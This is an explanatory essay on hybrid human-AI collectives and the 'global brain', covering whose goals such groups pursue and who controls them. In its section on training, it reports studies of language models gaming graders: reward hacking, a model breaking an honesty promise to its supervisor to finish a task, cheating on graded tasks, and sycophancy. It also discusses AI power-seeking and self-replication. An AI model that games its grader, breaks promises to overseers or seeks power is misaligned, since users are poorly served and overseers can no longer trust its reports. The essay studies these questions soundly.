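# Hybrid human-AI collectives and the global brain: whose goals they pursue and who controls them

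## What a hybrid collective is and what it means for one to have goals

A hybrid collective is a group of people and AI systems whose exchanges produce results that neither the people nor the AI systems produce alone. Some writers expect such groups to merge through the Internet into one intelligent system for the whole planet, which they call a global brain. Others fear this outcome. The disagreement is largely about whether a group can have goals of its own and, if it does, who controls it.

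An ordinary exchange can form a small hybrid collective. A woman reads that her town's hospital will close and asks an AI assistant whether this is true. The assistant replies that the health authority plans to close one ward by spring. She posts this answer on a public forum, where a nurse writes that the authority has postponed the closure. Someone else disputes that and links to the minutes of a meeting. A month later, a stranger asks a different AI system about the hospital. That system searches the web, finds the thread and combines the first assistant's summary, the nurse's correction and the minutes into an answer that nobody planned and no participant had in full beforehand.

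The systems theorist Francis Heylighen calls this kind of coordination stigmergy. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he explains that people's actions leave traces in a shared medium and the traces prompt further actions, so the activity builds on its own results. His main example is Wikipedia. Traces can carry mistakes as easily as corrections, though, so if the nurse was wrong, the stranger is now wrong too. A hybrid collective therefore need not produce good results. This distinguishes it from "hybrid intelligence", a term that Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, reserve for combinations of people and AI that do better together than either could separately and that keep learning from each other.

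It is hard to say where such a group ends. The forum thread might include the company that trained the assistant, the software that ranks the replies, or the people who read everything and wrote nothing. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in the laboratory. A slime mould spreads irregularly on an open surface, but inside a maze it settles on short paths between food sources. The walls only rule out some routes and hold no information about the best one, yet the mould would not find it without them. The layout of a forum may affect its users in a similar way, which is a reason to count the people who design it as part of the group even if they never post.

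Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems or decide better than its members could alone. If a hundred people guess the number of beans in a jar, their errors partly cancel, and the average is often closer to the true number than most of the guesses. But Hemmatian and colleagues report that once people see one another's estimates, the range of opinion narrows, the group's error rises and its members grow overconfident. The same may happen on a forum, where everyone sees the replies above their own.

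A complex adaptive system is made up of many parts that adjust to one another without full central control. City traffic is an example. When a bridge closes, drivers try other roads, find them crowded and switch again, until traffic settles into a new pattern that no central authority planned.

Weak emergence is behaviour of a whole that follows from its parts but is unexpected given the rules they obey. The standard example is the Glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. The Glider is a small cluster of cells that travels across the grid, although the rules don't include movement. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, studied Lenia, a relative of the game in which cells can take any value from 0 to 1. When they blanked out regions of the grid so that no information came from them, three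 of the four travelling patterns they studied turned away from those regions or skirted them. The rules contain no instruction to avoid anything. Every step follows from one fixed formula, but few people who read the formula would have predicted this behaviour.

### From the World Brain to the Internet

The idea of a planetary mind predates the internet. In *World Brain* (1938), the English novelist H. G. Wells called for a permanent world encyclopaedia, with a large staff to keep an index of all human knowledge up to date and open to everyone. He hoped it would give people a common purpose and so lead to peace. The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whose major works appeared only after his death in 1955, described the noosphere, a worldwide network of thought and communication in which humanity would reach spiritual union. In *The Phenomenon of Science*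 (1977), the computer scientist Valentin Turchin proposed a mechanism called a metasystem transition, in which separate wholes become parts of a larger whole that controls them. Single cells went through one when they formed multicellular organisms, and Turchin predicted that people would go through another by connecting their nervous systems directly. Heylighen, who recounts this history, cautions that such transitions are rare in biology because the larger whole needs some way to stop free riders, members who take the benefits and contribute nothing.

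The British physicist Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in 1982, in a book in which he put much of his hope in meditation. With the Internet, the phrase became a claim about technology. In 1995 the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a system tends to jump to a new level of organisation once it has enough parts that interact fast enough, and he compared a world population approaching 10 billion with the brain's supposed 10 billion neurons. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and notes that the usual estimate for the brain is now 100 billion. In 1996 Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen proposed algorithms by which the web could learn from its users, and with the mathematician Ben Goertzel he founded the Global Brain Group to discuss the subject. "Global brain" has since come to mean the network of people, computers and AI systems on the Internet, seen as one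 system that processes information for the planet. Heylighen describes a network that no one controls, unlike Wells, who wanted a central staff. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term to warn about AI services that combine.

### When a group has a goal

People say that a company wants to grow or that the market expects a recession, and sometimes this is only a figure of speech. Three tests help tell when it is more than that: whether the group recovers from disturbance, whether it has procedures for reaching decisions, and whether treating it as an agent improves predictions.

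The test of recovery comes from cybernetics, the study of communication and control in complex systems. The textbook example is a thermostat, which turns up the heating when an open window cools the room and keeps it up until the room returns to the set temperature. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, generalises this with attractors. An attractor is a state or set of states towards which a system moves from many starting points, and those starting points form its basin. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, compares attractors to lakes and basins to the land that drains into them. A system returns to its attractor after a disturbance that leaves it inside the basin, but a larger disturbance may send it to a different attractor.

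A ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl also returns to the same place, so the definition needs one more condition. For Heylighen, a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* distinguishes the ball, which settles without effort, from a goal-directed system, which must actively intervene to hold a state that would otherwise be lost. A system can meet this condition without having a mind. The patterns in Lenia, for example, recover their shape after many disturbances, and Cool and colleagues describe preserving that shape as what appears to be their more fundamental goal. By this test, a group can therefore have a goal that its members have never discussed, but passing the test is little evidence that the group thinks.

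A stricter test concerns a group's procedures. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that some organised groups are agents in their own right. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. A group has no brain to hold these states, so it needs procedures for forming and revising its judgements, and the choice of procedure can change the judgement. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* illustrates this with three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

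| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The appellant wins by two to one if the judges vote on the conclusion, but loses if they vote on each ground and then apply the law, because the majority rejects both grounds. The judges' opinions are the same in both cases. The views in the majority row are also inconsistent, since they favour a retrial but reject every reason for one, so a court that wants consistent views cannot take a majority on every question. List and Pettit extend this point with formal proofs that a group that keeps its judgements consistent cannot, in general, derive its view on each issue from its members' views on that issue alone. List notes that in extreme cases the group holds a view that no member shares.

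Critics reply that the individual members still explain everything a group does. *Accounting for groups*, a direct answer to List and Pettit, studied a powerful international regulatory board and found that its judgements broke each of List and Pettit's axioms in ways that the members' own conduct readily explains. The retrial case raises the same suspicion. Suppose the court votes ground by ground, and Judge A, who wants a retrial, votes that the confession was forced even though he does not believe it. The majority now accepts that ground and the appellant wins. Someone who treats the court as an agent will conclude that it believes the confession was forced, when Judge A's vote was a tactic to get the retrial. The procedure still matters, because the tactic works only when the court votes ground by ground, but the objection does show that a formal decision can hide whose goal a group is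 serving.

The prediction test goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system is an agent if an observer can predict its behaviour well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. List treats passing the test as good evidence of agency rather than its definition. Pedestrians who happen to share a street fail, because calling them an agent explains nothing about where they go. In List's view, workers on strike also fail because, although they act together, each worker still decides individually.

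A related question, whether a set of AI agents is more than a collection, now has a numerical form. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of AI agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, the numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the only feedback was "too high" or "too low". The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others were playing. One of Riedl's measures is

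S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is the guess of agent k (adjusted for its equal share of the target), and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The sum runs over all the agents. If S is positive, the group's present error says more about its next error than the agents' separate guesses do, even when added up. In the main experiments, with ten agents to a group, Riedl found signs of such emergence under every condition. But agents with bare instructions showed little alignment with one another. Only when each had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do did they complement one another in pursuit of the target. A group can thus have a pattern of its own without having a shared goal.

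A market and a company differ greatly in how far they can be said to have goals. After a bad harvest the price of wheat jumps, buyers switch to other grains, farmers plant more, and supply and demand come back into balance. The market recovers in a sense, by several routes and through much work by traders and farmers, though the price need not return to its old level. But it has no procedure for choosing goals. An exchange has rules for matching orders, and no rule by which the market as a whole could decide that bread should be cheap, or reverse that decision. We can also predict a market better without treating it as an agent. The ordinary explanation of a price adds up what buyers and sellers want and ascribes no desire to the market itself, even though a price can look like a belief about the future.

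A company normally passes all three tests. If it loses its main supplier, it finds another and goes on selling. It forms and drops plans through its board, budgets and votes. Economists routinely predict what firms will do by treating them as rational agents, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, goes further and counts corporations as artificial intelligent agents that already exist. The forum thread about the hospital, by contrast, is closer to the market.

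List and Pettit developed their account for groups of people, and philosophers have not settled how far it applies to groups that also include AI systems. In July 2025, the Institute for Ethics in AI held a meeting at Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, which still listed as an open question whether AI systems could be members of a group agent at all.

### Where the goals come from

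A group can have a goal that its members didn't choose. In the simplest case, an owner sets the goal, much as a thermostat's designer decides that it will regulate temperature. A firm that runs AI accounts to sell shoes has built such a collective, and the collective's goal is to sell shoes whatever customers say in reply. In other cases, the goal results from the members' choices. If most users of a forum like local news and upvote it, the front page comes to favour local news, even if none of them set out to give the forum a theme.

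The interaction can also produce an outcome that nobody chose. Hemmatian and colleagues give the example of correlated trading algorithms. Each program trades for its owner's profit, but programs that react alike can make prices swing violently, which no owner wanted. A single crash is not a goal, but an unchosen outcome begins to resemble one when it comes back after people push against it. Suppose several news sites discover that angry headlines hold readers. An editor who dislikes the anger tones down the headlines, loses readers to the other sites and goes back to angry ones. The angry headlines pass the test of recovery, even though every editor might prefer to be rid of them.

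Biologists know a more basic version of this. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose target comes from a designer, with a living organisation, whose most primitive goal, to keep itself going, comes from the organisation itself. It is uncertain whether groups of people and machines acquire such a goal, but this possibility worries people most because no one would have to intend it.

Most real collectives mix these origins. The forum's owner may rank posts to keep people on the site, while members vote for what they like and their quarrels develop in ways nobody planned. One way to find out which influence dominates is to change something and watch what happens. If the owner alters the ranking rule and the front page changes with it, the owner's goal has a strong influence, but if the old pattern returns within a week, something else is maintaining it.

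### What it means to control one

Control is the ability of identifiable people to understand, redirect and stop a system. To understand it, they must be able to explain its behavior and roughly predict what it will do next. To redirect it, they must change the outcome it returns to, which takes more than disturbing it once. To stop it, they must be able to end its activity with consequences they can accept. People often have one of these abilities without the others. A technician can switch off a server without knowing what its programs were doing, and an economist may understand a market panic but have no way to end it.

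Cyberneticians use the word "control" differently. For them, a thermostat controls the temperature because it suppresses disturbances, so a system can be full of control in this sense while no person controls it. The two senses can conflict. An attempt to redirect a system is also a disturbance, so the better the system resists disturbances, the harder it is for people to change its course. Timing also matters, because according to *How can we think the complex?*, a tiny disturbance can decide which attractor a system enters, whereas large ones may have little effect once it has arrived.

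The word "identifiable" matters because it is easy to lose track of who is responsible for what a group does. List names three roles through which people can answer for the actions of a group or an AI system: they carry out the actions, authorise them, or design the system. Even when people fill these roles, their combined blame may seem too small for the harm done. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and killed almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. If the roles are spread over an AI developer, a platform and several million users, it may be even harder to name anyone who could have stepped in.

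Four questions therefore apply to any hybrid collective, whether it is a single thread or a supposed global brain. How do people and AI connect in it? Where do its goals come from? Who can stop or redirect it? And what does the evidence show, as opposed to what its admirers and critics expect?

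## Heylighen's global brain: a network no one controls

Francis Heylighen's global brain began as a plan to improve hyperlinks. Whoever writes a web page normally chooses its links, and a poor link stays until the writer changes it. Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed that readers' browsing should improve the links, so that the web would learn from use, as a brain does.

### How the web could learn

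The plan borrows the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire in close succession. Heylighen explains the web's version in *The Global Brain FAQ*, which he wrote for Principia Cybernetica Web in 2000. If a user opens two pages soon after each other, the link between them gains weight, or a new link appears if there was none. Each page displays only links above a minimum weight, so a link that readers neglect may eventually disappear.

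Suppose a site has pages about bread, yeast and beer, with no learned links between them. A link's weight rises by 1 when a reader goes straight from one page to the other, and by 0.5 when the reader opens one page in between. It falls by 0.2 after any visit that doesn't use the link, and a page displays the link only while its weight is at least 1. These amounts are illustrative, and the table ignores links in the reverse direction.

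| Visit | Reader's route | Bread to yeast | Yeast to beer | Bread to beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bread, yeast, beer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Bread, yeast, beer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Bread, beer | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Bread, beer | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The first reader finds the pages with a search engine. After the second visit, the link from bread to beer reaches 1 and appears on the bread page, although nobody decided to put it there. The next two readers take this shortcut. After four more visits like theirs, the links to and from yeast would fall to 0.8 and disappear.

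A process called spreading activation uses the learned associations to find pages. A program working for a user gives some activation to a page that interests the user, and that page passes the activation along its links in proportion to their weights. If the bread page receives one unit after the second visit, when its links to yeast and beer have weights of 2 and 1, it passes two-thirds of the unit to yeast and one-third to beer. Yeast then passes its two-thirds to beer, the only page it links to. Beer has received one unit in total and yeast two-thirds, so the program recommends beer first, even though bread links more strongly to yeast. This kind of search can find a page that contains none of the user's keywords, which helps people who have only a vague idea of what they want.

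Online shops already used a simpler version in 2000. Amazon, for example, showed customers what other buyers of the same book had bought. Extending the method to the whole web was harder, because servers would have to agree on a protocol for exchanging weights. Heylighen thought it would be easier to collect the browsing behaviour of millions of people in one huge database, as search engines did. He also thought this fitted poorly with a self-organising network and would probably be only a short-term solution. But the companies behind today's large search engines and recommendation systems took much the same route, and they decide what their algorithms reward. The same learning rule can therefore run in a network without a centre or in one with an owner. Heylighen's colleague Ben Goertzel wanted a centre and proposed putting an AI there.

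### From pages to problems

Web learning only helps people find information. In *Challenge Propagation* (2014), Heylighen described a network that also carries out tasks. A challenge is any situation that invites someone to act, whether a problem to solve or an opportunity to use. Each agent, which may be a person, program or organisation, deals with the part of a challenge it can handle and passes on the rest. If the next agent makes progress, the link to it grows stronger, and similar challenges become more likely to follow the same route.

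A farmer, for example, photographs a diseased maize leaf. An app on her phone identifies a fungus but has no information on local treatments, so it forwards the case to an agricultural adviser. The adviser knows which treatment works and contacts a supplier that has it in stock. The farmer gets her treatment without anyone needing to know at the start who could solve the whole problem. This success strengthens the links from app to adviser and from adviser to supplier, so a similar photograph from a neighbour reaches the right people sooner.

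Someone still has to judge whether an agent has made progress. If the network counts a sale as success, the link to the supplier grows stronger even when the maize dies, and the network directs more farmers to the same shop. If success depends on the farmer's report instead, what the network learns is closer to what she wanted. Heylighen's model explains how a network could learn to solve problems, but whoever defines success strongly influences which problems it solves. The model is theoretical, and no one has yet built a planetary network to this design.

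### The market comparison

Heylighen argues that the global brain would have no goals apart from people's own. He compares it to a market, whose overall goal is to satisfy demand, which is simply what the public wants. If people wanted less pollution, the network would lead them to cleaner products. It would also serve minority tastes, finding more early jazz for one user and more baroque music for another.

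Heylighen is just as confident about control. Principia Cybernetica Web says that everyone who is part of the global brain controls it, and that it would cease to exist if people stopped using it. The learning web can only give advice, which users may ignore. Heylighen accepts that the network will sometimes react in unpredictable or undesirable ways, as markets do when they produce booms and busts, inequality or pollution. Governments respond to these market problems with regulations and taxes. For the global brain, he suggests that a supranational body representing all users should change a standard or add a safeguard to an algorithm when necessary. His model is the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web.

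In a market, however, influence depends on money, so a rich buyer has more effect on what is supplied than a poor one. Web learning gives influence according to visits, so someone who browses all day has more than someone who goes online once a week, and a program can have far more than either. If 1,000 people each go once from the bread page to the yeast page, while a company's program goes 10,000 times from the bread page to the company's shop, the link to the shop gains ten times as much weight. Heylighen's privacy protection makes this harder to correct. He wanted servers to receive only the information that some user X had moved from one page to another, not X's identity. With so little information, 10,000 people will be hard to distinguish from one program posing as them.

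What people do also doesn't always match what they want. The network learns from behaviour, so a man who worries about pollution but always books the cheapest flight teaches it to offer cheap flights. Even when each choice reflects what someone wants, the choices may add up to something nobody wanted, such as a financial crash or the angry headlines described earlier. The network's goals come from its users in the sense that it computes them from what users do, but users would not necessarily approve of the result.

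A regulator could correct some of this, but the World Wide Web Consortium is a weak model for one. Its members are fee-paying organisations, many of them companies, and it can't compel anyone to follow its standards. A body that could change the algorithms would be more useful, because its officials could redirect the system. But an organisation would then control Heylighen's network, which is supposed to have no controller, and users would need some way to hold the officials to account. The officials would also have trouble understanding what they regulated. Heylighen concedes that the reasons for the network's decisions would be too numerous for any one person to grasp. He expects the network to simplify them, so the regulator would have to rely on the network's own account of its decisions.

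The final safeguard is that people can leave. But Heylighen predicts that those who join will gain such an advantage that others will have to imitate them, and he doubts that many people will choose to stay outside. For example, a hotel that takes its rooms off the booking sites loses guests to the hotel next door, while the sites carry on as before. To stop the network, a large share of its users would have to leave together, and they would probably need the network to organize their departure. Some writers fear that even a mass withdrawal would have little effect if AI came to do most of the work people now do.

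### Uniformity and majority rule

When Heylighen wrote, critics were comparing the global brain to the Borg, the television villains who share one mind. He replied that a collective without differences would be stupid, because if everybody made the same choices, the whole would be no smarter than one person. He appealed to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, according to which a system can cope with a wide range of disturbances only if it has a wide enough range of responses. For example, if every ant in a colony kept to the existing trails, the colony would starve once the food at the end of them ran out.

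A related fear is that web learning would impose the taste of the majority, since popular links grow and unpopular ones fade. Heylighen answers that the algorithm only adds links and leaves an author's original ones in place. Different communities also visit different sites, so each site adapts to its own readers. Even quantum gravity researchers or followers of the Heaven's Gate cult could use the system to find one another, and people who fit into no community would still get personal recommendations.

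These replies are only partly convincing. An author's link may survive but go unseen below ten popular ones, and Heylighen calls attention the scarce resource of the information age. Serving each community separately protects minorities, but it also helps cult members hear mainly from other cult members. The network then contains many views, but each person meets few of them. Web learning can also reduce diversity within a community. In the three-page example, the third reader went straight from bread to beer because two earlier readers had made that link visible. If most readers follow the visible links, the weights reflect earlier choices more than fresh judgement. Hemmatian and colleagues' warning about people who see one another's estimates applies here too.

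### Whether mixed groups do better

Heylighen sums up his case against fears that AI will replace people by saying that "something plus brain will be always greater than just something". If he is right, a group of people and AI should outperform AI alone. Researchers have since tested such groups, and the results depend heavily on how they work.

The best case for Heylighen comes from medicine. In *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written descriptions of patients and combined 40,762 differential diagnoses by doctors, which are ranked lists of what might be wrong, with the answers of five language models. The doctors and models worked separately. The researchers translated every diagnosis into standard medical terms, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as the same answer, then pooled the lists,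 giving more weight to diagnoses near the top.

An example shows how pooling can help. Suppose a diagnosis scores 1 for each first place and a half for each second place. One doctor suspects pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, another puts the clot first, and a model lists heart failure and then the clot. Pneumonia and heart failure each score 1, while the clot scores 2 and wins, although two of the three put something else first. In the study, mixed groups did better than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models, mainly because people and models made different mistakes. Doctors often had the right diagnosis when the models missed it. This supports Heylighen's claim about diversity, at least for written cases and for members who never see one another's answers.

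The usual arrangement, in which a person sees an AI system's suggestion and then decides, has a poorer record. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than people alone, so a company that compares its staff's work before and after they get an AI assistant may see an improvement and miss that the AI would have done better by itself.

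Pairs of a person and an AI generally did better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one experiment, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, whereas people who are poor at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Losses were also concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, had significantly better results, though only about a tenth of the effects came from them.

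"Always greater" is therefore false. AI systems have improved greatly since these experiments, so if the pattern holds, a person who reviews an AI's decisions will now more often make them less accurate. That loss may be worth accepting for the sake of control, but people then have to justify the human role on those grounds, not by claiming that the group is smarter.

### Whether AI brings goals of its own

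Heylighen's early writings treated machines mainly as channels between people. AI systems now hold conversations and carry out plans, but Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, don't bring goals of their own into the network. He calls them allotelic, meaning that others set their goals. They can form subgoals in pursuing what a user asks for, but they can't choose the overall purpose.

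Heylighen's argument starts with organisms, which must keep rebuilding themselves out of energy and materials or die. Natural selection eliminated those that did too little to sustain themselves, so the survivors have a built-in drive to keep themselves going. Competition for scarce resources also made them selfish, and social animals developed an appetite for rank and power. A language model has no such history and does not produce its own parts. He expects that if the data centre lost electricity, the model would stop and do nothing to restore the supply.

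People select AI systems for usefulness, which Heylighen infers should make the systems submissive rather than domineering. He worries more about sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with them, and points to cases in which chatbots encouraged delusions that ended in psychosis or suicide. He still expects people and AI to form a global brain in which each makes up for the other's limits.

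The best-known objection is that an AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. More resources and fewer obstacles help with almost any goal, so a system whose only goal was to make paperclips might seek both. Heylighen replies that no system could work out how to do this. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible forms, and no computer could check how each would affect the goal. Language models avoid this search by choosing a plausible continuation at each step. They learned what is plausible from human writing, where people mostly condemn murder and theft, so they are unlikely to choose steps of that kind. An AI that tried to remove every possible obstacle would have to plan for termites, hurricanes and software bugs, and would never finish.

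This is a good argument that no system can find the best possible route to power, but a route can be far from the best and still work. The would-be Roman emperors whom Heylighen mentions as examples of the human drive for power dealt with a few rivals without listing every obstacle. Human writing also contains many believable plans for gaining power, so a system that follows what is plausible could still find one.

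### What training selects

The claim about usefulness is easier to test. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which feedback strengthens successful responses, as a form of selection. But developers cannot select for usefulness directly, so they select for a score, often given by a program. Heylighen himself discusses reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers meant.

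The mathematics of selection suggests how other traits could spread along with success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is reproductive success, w̄ is its average and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. Imagine that a model's answers reproduce in proportion to their scores. Half of 100 answers are written with the grader in mind, and 80% of these pass, against 40% of the others. The covariance is 0.1 and the average success is 0.6, so the share of grader-minded answers rises by about 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%. Real training adjusts a network's parameters instead of breeding answers, but in a simple simulated policy *Trait Hitchhiking* found that a version of the equation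 tracked the changes closely. Traits that went with reward became more common. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread at all, which helps Heylighen to the extent that models never start out acting on a wish for power.

Whether models do come to follow their graders was the subject of an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. The difficulty is that a model that serves its users and one that serves the grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore set the two against each other. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents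 reverse the two. The measure is

gap = R(grader favours the style, users oppose it) − R(grader opposes the style, users favour it)

where R is how often the model writes in that style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers first checked the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please one party or another, and on short programming tasks it picked out the right party each time.

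They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor that it will be honest, but later can finish its work only by breaking that promise. The documents now put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose, while the balance between users and other authorities changed comparatively little.

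These results are consistent with the claim that AI gets its goals from outside, since a grader is outside too, but they contradict the inference that those goals are the user's. A model that follows its grader serves whoever built the grader or, if the grader has a flaw, a purpose that nobody chose. The experiment also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking and did not set out to separate them. Only the second would seriously challenge Heylighen's view that AI has no drive to preserve itself.

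It is uncertain how general the effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may also be limited to certain settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which invited cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks, but in normal conversation it behaved much as Heylighen would expect and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It complied only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

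Developers can also change what training selects for. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small share of exercises in qualities such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's training, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests for deception and reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan measured how often newer AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but above 10% for models from several other companies. Low rates of cheating are good for users but don't rule out reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model will also behave well when it expects its grader to reward honesty.

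Theory gives some reason to expect more reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that varied training favours it, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit that works for one task may fail on the next. If the toy model is right, the broad training that makes AI useful to a global brain would also make it focus more on what its graders reward, unless developers counteract this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test such arguments.

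Heylighen allows one exception to his reassurance. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection would favour those that spread best, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Such agents could evolve a drive of their own and compete with people for resources such as electricity. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the ability to replicate. However, it is unclear who could enforce that advice in a network that no one controls.

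## Goertzel's proposal: an AI at the centre of the global brain

Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and early member of Heylighen's Global Brain Group, proposed turning the web itself into an AI, which would then draw people into its thinking. This was more radical than links that learn from readers. Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* dates the idea, which Goertzel called the WorldWideBrain, to 1996. The design had no centre at first, but Goertzel added one later. Much of his current work is on ways to stop any company or state from owning such a system.

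### A web that thinks

In the 1990s no single computer came near the power of a human brain, and a giant one seemed likely to be outdated soon after it was built. Goertzel's *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence* imagines engineers who start wiring together 100,000 of the best chips in 1996 and finish three years later. Because chip speeds were doubling about every 18 months, the machine would match only 25,000 of the latest chips by 1999 and about 6,000 by 2002. Goertzel wanted to run his AI on the web instead, because the many owners of its computers keep replacing them. Today, however, companies build enormous data centres and accept that the chips will age, so the most capable AI runs on machines that a few firms control.

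Goertzel's design, WebMind, makes each web page a small program as well as a document. The page keeps the links its author gave it and adds weighted links to pages with related content. A new page moves around the network until it finds related pages. Activation then spreads from it, much as in Heylighen's system, and a page that receives a lot of activation searches harder for more links. Other programs represent categories of pages and patterns among those categories. Unlike Heylighen's web, where the weights record what readers did, WebMind has programs that look for patterns themselves.

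People would join this system by using it. Suppose an engineer asks why a pump keeps failing. The system finds the manual and a complaint from another factory, and she replies that both factories had fitted the wrong size of seal. Her reply becomes a page linked to the manual and the complaint, and the next time a pump fails, the system suggests checking the seal. Goertzel imagined this happening across tens of thousands of company networks, with people's questions, answers and daily work feeding one self-organising intelligence.

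Goertzel recognised that nobody could impose such a design on the web, so he hoped that individual sites would adopt it and exchange activation with each other. Each site would keep a simplified model of its neighbours and use their requests to infer the image they had of it. His own site held academic papers, science fiction and pages about the actress Julie Delpy, so a psychology society would have a different image of it than Delpy's fans would. He thought these images would cluster into a few "subselves", each with its own way of handling requests.

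### Web mind and societal mind

Goertzel distinguishes two kinds of global brain. A global Web mind is an intelligent network that interacts with people but remains separate from them. A global societal mind is a whole society, including the network, that thinks as one system. Peter Russell's global brain was of the societal kind, with only a minor role for computers.

Goertzel expected a Web mind to lead to a societal mind in one of two ways. People might connect their brains to it or copy their minds into it, which he thought would eventually happen. Or they might do more and more of their work and leisure online, until their habits formed part of the network's memory and the network shaped their habits in return. He noted that the network could influence people strongly just by changing the computer environments where they spend their time. Conversely, a society that began to think as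 one system would need fast communication among its members, so it would develop something like an intelligent Internet.

The route through everyday use matters more for control because it needs no new technology and people don't have to decide to join. The engineer only wanted her pump to work, but once her factory relies on the system's suggestions, she is part of the societal mind even if she has never heard of it.

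### Would it be sane?

Goertzel found that the members of the Global Brain Group agreed on nearly everything about the coming web intelligence but argued about whether it would be sane.

In mid-1996 *Wired* magazine printed a parody by David Williams in which a fictitious Dr Viermenhouk announces that humanity is already a single organism, "a big, appallingly stupid fungus" that can only eat and grow and will die when the food runs out. Heylighen, whom the piece mocked by name, took it with good humour. Turchin was annoyed, because he hoped the global brain would unite people in a shared awareness. Goertzel thought the joke had a serious point, because a superorganism might live off people instead of serving them. Growth is, in a sense, the fungus's goal, but none of its members chose it.

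Russell had a similar fear. He found 18 of the 19 characteristics of living organisms in human society. The missing one was reproduction, because people have not yet settled another planet. But he thought society was behaving like a cancer, whose cells grow at the expense of the body until they destroy it. He blamed a self-centred and materialistic outlook, and thought people would have to change inwardly before a global brain could be healthy.

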